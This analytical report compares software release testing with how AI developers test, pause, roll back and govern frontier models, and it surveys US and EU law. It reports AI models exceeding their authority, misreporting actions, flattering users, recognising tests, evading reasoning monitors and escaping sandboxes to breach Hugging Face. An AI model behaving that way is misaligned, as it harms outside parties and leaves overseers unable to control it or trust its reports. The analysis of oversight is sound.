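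A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving testers the final checkpoint, as OpenAI did when it gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a "railfree" version. But the model or its safeguards may still change after testing. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Two days later it revised its *System Card* (2026), which had described an initial version of one safeguard that the company had since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its scores for older models may come from later versions and differ from the scores at launch. The instructions that a product adds to each conversation also affect results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it receives on the company's website than without them.

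Software teams deal with the same difficulty by freezing the product. Near the end of a project they stop adding features and build a release candidate, which they will ship unless somebody finds a serious flaw. Testers then rerun the old tests, including those for flaws the team has already fixed, which is called regression testing. If a serious flaw turns up, the developers change as little as possible, build a second candidate and repeat the tests. A repair to a browser may alter only a few lines of code, and engineers can look up which other parts depend on them, whereas further training can alter billions of a model's parameters at once, and nobody can trace the effects in the same way.

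OpenAI also runs regression tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it used a fixed set of attacks concerning biology, violence and cybersecurity that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show whether Astra learned to resist attacks in general or only one attacker's style. Older models did worse, partly because the attacks were designed for them. Astra's high scores show that it resists known attacks and some similar ones, but are weaker evidence that it resists attacks designed for Astra. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that changed their approach over several messages, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt.

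*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes something like the frozen release candidate for AI. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact parameters. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later. The rule would apply even to use by the company's own staff, but only for models substantially more capable than those that had already completed the wait. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

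The hash would prove that the tested and released parameters were the same, but it would not cover filters or added instructions. The rule might discourage late repairs, because a retrained model has a new hash and would normally have to wait again. A developer that found a moderate flaw on the ninth day of a ten-day period might prefer not to fix it.

### When to stop testing

Software engineers have a standard way to think about how long to test. Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published its basis, a formula for how quickly testers find faults, in 1979. Suppose a program starts with *a* faults and testers find the remaining ones at a rate of *b* per week. By week *t* they will have found

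*a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

faults. They find many at first and then fewer each week, because fewer remain.

Repairing a fault costs *c*₁ before release and a larger amount, *c*₂, afterwards, when the maker may have to send out an urgent update and compensate customers. Each week of delay costs *c*₃ in wages, lost sales and any advantage it gives to rivals. If the maker releases the program after *T* weeks and eventually repairs every fault, the total cost is

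*c*₁*a*(1 − e^(−*bT*)) + *c*₂*a*e^(−*bT*) + *c*₃*T*

Every fault found before release saves *c*₂ − *c*₁. At week *T* the testers are finding *ab*e^(−*bT*) faults per week, so another week is worthwhile as long as (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*ab*e^(−*bT*) is greater than *c*₃. Setting the two equal gives the best time to stop:

*T* = (1/*b*) ln[*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃]

For a program with 100 faults, a rate *b* of 0.1 and a saving of 10 for each fault found early, a delay cost of 10 per week gives *T* = 10 × ln 10, or about 23 weeks. By then 10 faults remain and the testers are finding one per week, which saves exactly what the week's delay costs. A delay cost of 50 per week gives *T* = 10 × ln 2, or about 7 weeks, and leaves 50 faults. At 100 or more per week, the maker would save money by not testing at all.

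The number of faults left at the best stopping time is *c*₃/[*b*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)], which does not depend on *a*, the number of faults at the start. A program that starts with 200 faults should get about seven more weeks of testing than one that starts with 100, but both would ship with the same number of faults. A higher cost of delay, however, would leave more faults in the finished product.

The formula also helps assess OpenAI's reply about automation. Suppose automated tools double *b* to 0.2 while a week's delay still costs 10. The best test then lasts 15 weeks instead of 23 and leaves 5 faults instead of 10. A shorter test can therefore be better, and the fall from six months to a few days does not by itself prove that OpenAI's testing got worse. But a rise in the cost of delay also shortens the test, and then more faults remain. Outsiders who know only how long a test lasted cannot tell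 which of these shortened it. They would also need to know how many faults the testers found and how many were discovered after release.

### Why the formula fits AI poorly

The formula assumes that the set of faults does not change. This is nearly true of a frozen release candidate, but less so of ordinary software, where new code brings new bugs. With an AI model, the set can grow even if the parameters are frozen. Someone may connect the model to an email account, where hidden instructions in a message become dangerous for the first time, or invent a kind of prompt that no tester considered.

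New versions can also lose some of the previous version's protections. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it saw weaker resistance to jailbreaks in GPT-6.2 Astra and adjusted what the model refuses. A developer that relied on the previous version's test results would have missed both changes.

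The formula also assumes that a repair removes one fault and adds none. The classifier that OpenAI added to stop GPT-4o from imitating users' voices broke this assumption, because it ends the conversation whenever it raises an alarm, even a false one. In OpenAI's tests, it caught every meaningful departure from the approved voices, but about 1 in 25 of its alarms was false in English, and 1 in 20 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might cut off harmless conversations in languages other than English. It was probably still worth adding, because cutting off a harmless conversation is a milder fault than imitating a user's voice.

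If the side effects of each repair create half a new fault on average, the number of faults falls at half the normal rate. In the first example above, 23 weeks of testing would leave about 32 faults instead of 10. If each repair created more than one new fault, further testing and repair would make the product worse. Software has this problem too, but regression tests and small, traceable changes help limit new faults.

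The formula counts only the maker's costs, which is its most serious weakness for public safety. Some failures after release do hurt the maker. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, three days after releasing it. The US government had barred foreigners from using the model, reportedly because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic did not restore access until July 1. But if a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients.

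In the example with a delay cost of 50, the maker saves 10 for each fault found early and stops after 7 weeks. If each fault left in the product also does 90 worth of harm to other people, counting that harm raises the saving to 100, and the best test lasts about 30 weeks instead of 7 and leaves 5 faults. Delay can also harm other people, for instance if a model would have helped doctors or network defenders in the meantime, and counting that harm would shorten the test. The formula also treats every fault as equally serious, which is reasonable for minor crashes but not for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, where one missed fault could outweigh all the others.

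## The decision to release, and what can be repaired afterwards

In a real company, people decide whether to release a product rather than simply applying the stopping-time formula, and they can overrule the testers. They also know how easily they could fix a fault later. A company that can fix almost anything overnight has less reason to delay a release than one whose mistakes are permanent.

### Who can stop a software release

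Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the security adviser does a final security review shortly before release. The adviser goes through the threat models, the output of the testing tools and any exceptions the team has requested, and compares the remaining flaws with the bug bar, but doesn't attack the product again. A product can pass outright or pass with exceptions, which the team must correct in the next version. The team must also prepare for flaws that survive the review. Before release, it must name people who can authorise an emergency fix at any hour, and store the code and documents needed to make one.

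Many consumer programs also need approval from a company that has no stake in their launch date. Apple reviews every app and update before it appears in the App Store. In 2024 it rejected about 1.9 million of the 7.8 million submissions it reviewed, though developers can fix the problem and resubmit. Apple handles most submissions within a day, which is enough time to notice an app that crashes or misleads customers but far too little for a penetration test.

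Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo check games for their consoles against a long list of technical requirements before the games go on sale. The requirements cover, for example, what happens when a player unplugs the controller or runs out of storage while saving. A game that fails goes back to the studio, which may then miss its launch date.

However, the console makers can be lenient. In December 2020 the Polish studio CD Projekt released *Cyberpunk 2077*, which ran so badly on older consoles that Sony withdrew it from its online shop about a week later and offered refunds. The game had passed certification, and a CD Projekt executive told investors he could only assume that the console makers had trusted the studio to fix the problems by launch day. Sony resumed sales in June 2021.

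AI models are mostly not subject to this kind of review. Apple reviews the ChatGPT app for the iPhone, but the model runs on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can replace it without submitting anything to Apple.

Outsiders sometimes stop a release without any formal power over it. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature of a new line of Windows computers due on sale that June. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds and let the user search the pictures, for instance to find a web page from the week before. Security researchers ran a preview version and found that it kept the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database. Any malicious program running under the user's account could read the database, and one researcher published a small tool that copied all of its contents.

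Microsoft first made Recall optional and promised encryption and an identity check. A week later it pulled the feature from the launch. Volunteer testers received it in November 2024 and the general public in April 2025. Microsoft's own review should have caught the problem, because a malicious program running under the user's account is one of the first attackers a threat model should consider. Weeks before the announcement, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The researchers succeeded because they could run the software on their own machines. Nobody outside an AI company can do that with an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

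### OpenAI's capability thresholds

A software team's release rule mostly concerns flaws in the product, while an AI developer's rule often starts with what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
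|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives real help to someone with basic training in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
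| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

In biology and cybersecurity, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards that level requires.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and treat the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment or a test by outside experts.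 If the group decides that it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, request more tests or propose changes.

The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for them. The board of directors can reverse the decision. Similarly, senior executives at Microsoft can overrule the security adviser.

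The two companies' rules differ more in the test a release must pass. A bug bar that forbids known Critical flaws is fairly easy to apply, because someone can check the list of flaws. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who want to release the model also decide what counts as sufficient. Under certain conditions, they may accept weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

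In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model it called Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, because its early test results were so strong, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 3 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

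OpenAI had nevertheless released the model by the end of that month. It had planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first, and to train the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. So the highest threshold changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. This is consistent with the framework, which does not require a Critical model to stay unreleased. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so it was revising its standard for such models while trying to meet it. To prevent this, Microsoft requires a team to agree on its bug bar at the start of a project.

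### Stage reviews and safety cases

OpenAI requires safety reviews between research, internal use and public release, and the protections needed differ at each stage. Sandboxing and monitoring matter most during training. Once staff or customers give the model wider access, its own behavior and the controls built into the product become more important. Reviewers have to judge whether the combined protections are enough, given what the model can do and what it can access. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

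OpenAI has also started to require written arguments for training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well, so a badly designed grader can teach the model to cheat.

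According to thezvi, the guidelines cover checks on training tasks and graders, tests of the model's conduct, containment, monitoring and the remaining risk. They also call for written dissents and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and some ordinary technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent.

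OpenAI says that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can base a safety case on measured properties of the wing, whereas a safety case for a training run concerns a model that does not exist yet and has to rely on evidence from earlier, weaker models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

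According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which thezvi quotes at length, GPT-6.1 Astra would proceed with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, because it was not always honest about which actions it had or hadn't taken. These faults make each other worse, since someone whose agent deletes the wrong files can usually restore them, but only if the agent tells them about the deletion.

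The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and having it persist through difficulties. For example, an agent that needs a file it has no permission to open can stop and ask, which may annoy a user who wanted the job done overnight. Or it can look for another way to get the file, including ways the user would never have allowed. Training that rewards completed tasks could easily encourage the second response. It is uncertain whether that happened here, since Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

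Jain's statement gave no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. This was a fairly easy case because customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. A model that pleased its customers while endangering other people would be a harder test of the company's process. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of what its own testers found, and said so publicly.

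OpenAI scrapped the release but hoped to put the same base model, the version before reinforcement learning, through further training runs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor.

According to its system card, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI therefore released a model that was still somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of honesty. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that if models are getting better at recognising tests, an unchanged score means a developer is losing ground.

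Even a comparison with an older model depends on whose tests one uses. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings could be right, because the tests covered different situations, but together they make "no worse than the last model" an unreliable standard for release.

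### Patches, bug bounties and staged release

Software makers can leave some flaws for later because they can usually repair them one at a time. An engineer finds the faulty lines, changes them, reruns the regression tests and sends out a patch. But the patch protects only people who install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to hundreds of thousands of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

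Bug bounties help makers hear about flaws before criminals use them. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the maker pays according to its severity, and the researcher normally keeps quiet until a fix is ready. Google paid almost $12 million in bounties in 2024. AI developers have copied the idea. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. The company's framework lists bounty results among the evidence it might use to judge a model's safeguards. A fix for a browser flaw is generally permanent, but a model that has learned to refuse one jailbreak may still accept a reworded version.

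Staged release limits the damage from faults that nobody has reported. Apple, for example, lets an app's developer send an update to 1 percent of users with automatic updates on the first day, 2 percent on the second, then 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and everyone on the seventh. If crashes increase, the developer can pause the release. The first group needn't be large. If an update crashes one phone in 10,000, there is about a 95 percent chance of at least one crash in a group of 30,000.

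The American security company CrowdStrike skipped this step in July 2024. Its program Falcon, which protects business computers from attack, runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent small files describing new methods of attack to every customer at once, because such files are most useful while an attack is new.

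On July 19 one of these files made Falcon try to read a 21st item of data where there were only 20. Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike had run the file through an automated checker, but a flaw in the checker let it pass. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had failed. Most of them could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

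If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would have known within minutes. It has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. Staging works well for this kind of fault because a crash is immediate and obvious. It is much less useful against a security flaw that can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, because most of the first 1 percent of users aren't looking for one.

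### Rolling back a model

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it also tried the new version on a small group of users first. ChatGPT then began to flatter its users, praising foolish plans and agreeing with almost anything they said. OpenAI later said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The update had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. Flattery may therefore have improved the trial's results, so a small trial was unlikely to expose the fault.

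OpenAI repaired ChatGPT quickly. It first changed the instructions added to each conversation, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. Users did not have to install anything. In this respect, a model on the developer's servers is easier to repair than a program on millions of separate computers, and an episode like WannaCry, which harmed people who hadn't updated, can't happen in the same way.

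A rollback, however, discards an update's improvements along with its faults. OpenAI could not remove only the flattery, as an engineer might remove one faulty function from ordinary software. It had to restore the whole earlier model and work on a new update. A rollback also helps little if the earlier model has the same weakness, as it often will with jailbreaks. The developer can then add a filter or block particular accounts, but a more thorough repair requires further training, which may introduce new faults. After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later was consistent with that promise.

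AI developers also stage releases by choosing who gets access. OpenAI planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small group it had separately approved. This kind of staging keeps a dangerous ability away from most people but does less to test the safeguards. An app maker can use the experience of its first 1 percent of users to predict everyone else's because those users are representative. OpenAI can learn little from the good behaviour of approved security specialists about what would happen if anyone could use the same version, because they are unlike the criminals it worries about.

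None of these repairs works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, and took it down within a day. They said they had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft requires before release. Others had already copied the models and put them back online. With a hosted model, Microsoft could have cut off access, run the test and then restored access. For an open-weight model, testing before release is the last chance to find a fault while the developer can still withhold the model.

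### The Hugging Face incident and METR's argument

In its 2025 argument about theft, misuse by staff and misbehaviour during development, METR points out that training a model is much less reversible than letting people use it. A company can withdraw a hosted model from the public or stop its own employees from using it, which ends the risk from that use. But once the model exists, somebody could steal it even if nobody ever uses it or trains it again, and the company could not recall the thief's copy, just as WizardLM-2 could not be recalled.

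METR wants companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to build only models that their protections can handle. It also asks for better security and monitoring inside companies, public disclosure of dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The incident of July 2026 is the best test of this argument so far. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to Digital Trends, the models were trying to complete the task they had been given. Hugging Face was not a customer trying out a new product, and a review just before release would have come too late to protect it, because the harm happened during the testing that such a review would rely on.

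OpenAI's own findings also support METR. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company was protecting outsiders better from the models it sold than from those it was still testing. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay was a lenient test because the monitor's designers already knew what had gone wrong. But with a margin of more than 30 hours, even a much slower warning would have given staff time to act.

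The incident supports only part of the argument. Nobody stole a model, and no employee secretly misused one, so the case for those two dangers still rests on other evidence. The incident also raises a problem with METR's proposal to test for dangerous capabilities earlier. Earlier testing means running more powerful models in more experiments, often with their protections reduced, and each experiment is another chance for a model to escape. It would make people safer only if it came with the containment and monitoring that METR also wants. According to Axios, Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests, after Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access.

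METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, because it can prevent many harms, including outsiders' use of a model for cybercrime. It emphasizes other measures because it thinks companies have neglected them. The example of GPT-6.1 Astra supports testing before release, since OpenAI's tests caught the model exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions before customers encountered this behavior.

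### Pausing training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped work unrelated to an imminent release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to both the incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff conducted smaller ones to check the safeguards. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and required an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that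 it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

Anthropic, however, had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that what matters is taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

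The new measures did not prevent another escape. On September 20 a research model in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed on October 1. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, made a week into this pause, was separate, because Astra was not the model involved.

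In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Every request for output has to pass through it, and if it fails, the models stop too. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, however, and much of the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September may have been spent investigating the alert and deciding what to do, which a faster switch would not shorten. The monitor can now send the order itself, according to The Insider, and that could save more time than the switch.

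In November, OpenAI signed up four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments cover this earlier period, when models are in training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

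Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

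## What the law requires before sale, and what makers publish

OpenAI gave outside evaluators access in November, but no American law yet requires AI developers to do so. Many consumer products, including most software, also reach American buyers without any required testing. Critics often contrast the rules for AI with those for other products. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. The law on cars is looser than this comparison suggests.

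### Toys, cars, medical devices and apps

Children's products come closest to the popular idea of a product tested by law. An independent laboratory must test nearly all of them before sale, according to *Third Party Testing Guidance* from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The commission has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide, each for particular rules, so one toy may need tests at several. If the toy passes, its manufacturer or importer issues a certificate. A material change to the toy requires new tests of whatever the change affects, and a toy in continuous production also needs periodic tests. CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing* mentions an exception for registered small-batch makers, who may be able to skip some of the tests.

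Car makers certify their own cars. Under *49 USC 30115*, as published by OpenJurist, a maker declares to the dealer that the car meets the safety standards, and may not do so if reasonable care would have shown the declaration to be false. Selling a car without this certificate is illegal, according to the official text on GovInfo, but the government does not approve the car first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency instead buys a selection of new cars from ordinary dealers each year and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car fails, the agency investigates, and the maker may have to recall the model.

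The agency publishes its test procedures, so makers know what to expect, and it advises them to test more stringently than the procedures require. But makers can cheat a predictable test. American law does require a government certificate for exhaust emissions before sale, but Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars whose software recognised the official test and cut emissions only while it lasted. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured emissions on the road, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. An AI model that recognises a test could similarly mislead its testers, even if nobody designed it to.

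The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews security evidence for connected medical devices before they are sold. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Anyone who applies to sell one through the usual FDA routes has to show reasonable assurance that it is secure. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes the evidence the agency recommends, including fuzzing, tests of deliberate misuse and a penetration test.

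The penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants the firm's original report. The maker should also explain any decision to leave a flaw unfixed or to fix it in a later version. These are recommendations, and a maker can satisfy the statute in another way. Still, the FDA asks for facts that public accounts of AI testing often omit, such as how much time the testers had. The FDA doesn't normally publish the reports, so patients have to rely on its judgement.

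No comparable federal rule covers an ordinary app, game or browser. The Federal Trade Commission can act afterwards if a company misleads its customers about security. In 2017 it sued D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, for advertising strong security while selling products with well-known flaws, such as a built-in password that owners could not change. To settle the case in 2019, D-Link agreed to test its products for vulnerabilities before release.

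| Product in the US | Required before sale | Who tests | Government review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Laboratory tests and a certificate | An accepted outside laboratory | No general approval |
| Cars | A certificate of compliance with safety standards | The maker, with later government spot checks | None for safety |
| Connected medical devices that need FDA review | Evidence of security | The maker or testers it hires | Yes |
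| Ordinary apps and games | No general security test | Whoever the maker chooses, if anyone | None |

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

From December 11, 2027, makers of most software and connected devices sold in the European Union will have to meet security requirements, wherever they are based. The text of the Cyber Resilience Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires makers to assess a product's risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also test its security regularly and keep reports of the tests that show the product complies. The duty to test is at least as important as the ban on known vulnerabilities, because the ban alone would favour makers that never looked for any.

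Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, explains that makers must check whether new threats call for new tests, as well as repeating the same tests at intervals. They must also judge the remaining risk against the law's requirements, without lowering the standard to suit their commercial strategy or costs. This suggests that pressure to keep up with faster rivals would be a poor defence for inadequate testing.

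Most makers will check their own compliance, much as American car makers do. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* explains that the Act sets stricter rules for products it classes as "important", which it divides into two classes. The lower class includes browsers, operating systems, password managers and internet-connected toys that speak. Makers of these products can assess themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards or an accepted certification scheme. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. Firewalls are in the higher class and always need outside assessment or certification.

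Many of those standards don't exist yet. The first, which sets general principles, was published on November 18, 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced it the next day and said that more than 30 others, including standards for particular products, were still in preparation. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme*, a Czech article, reports that 17 final drafts, including one for connected toys, were ready in August but still needed consultation and formal approval. If the standards come too late, many makers of "important" products will have to find outside assessors at the same time.

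Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or attackers exploiting a flaw in their product. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that a fuller notification is due within 72 hours, followed by a final report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Act's other duties will cover products sold before December 2027 only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

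Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends partly on how people reach it. Software that runs only on the maker's servers is usually outside its scope, so a chatbot used through a website probably is too. The Act does cover a chatbot app that people install on a phone, along with any remote processing that the maker provides and the app needs to work. Because the Act is about cybersecurity, it would apply to a flaw that let a stranger read someone's conversations, but not to a chatbot that explained to its own user how to make a poison.

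### AI laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act deals with that second kind of failure, at least for the most capable models. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

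The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, the same one that describes 20 business days as appropriate for most outside tests. A developer that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and tests. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches properly and finds nobody suitable. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

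These rules barely address most products built on a model. The AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machines or toys, according to Lupa.cz. A small company that adds a personality and a few filters to someone else's model may therefore have no duty under the Act to test the product adversarially before selling it.

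California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law prescribes no particular test, minimum testing period or pass mark.

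OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the European code, and the document gives an idea of how much freedom those rules leave. Its tests are much like those under the company's Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths. The law has therefore made OpenAI account for smaller disasters than its own policy did, but OpenAI still decides how to examine each risk. It considers many risks of harmful manipulation, such as election interference, better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand.

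The main legal danger for a developer under SB 53 is breaking its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a "High" rating in cybersecurity, without certain protections against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework required those protections only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. Such a law could encourage developers to write vague frameworks, which contain fewer promises they could break.

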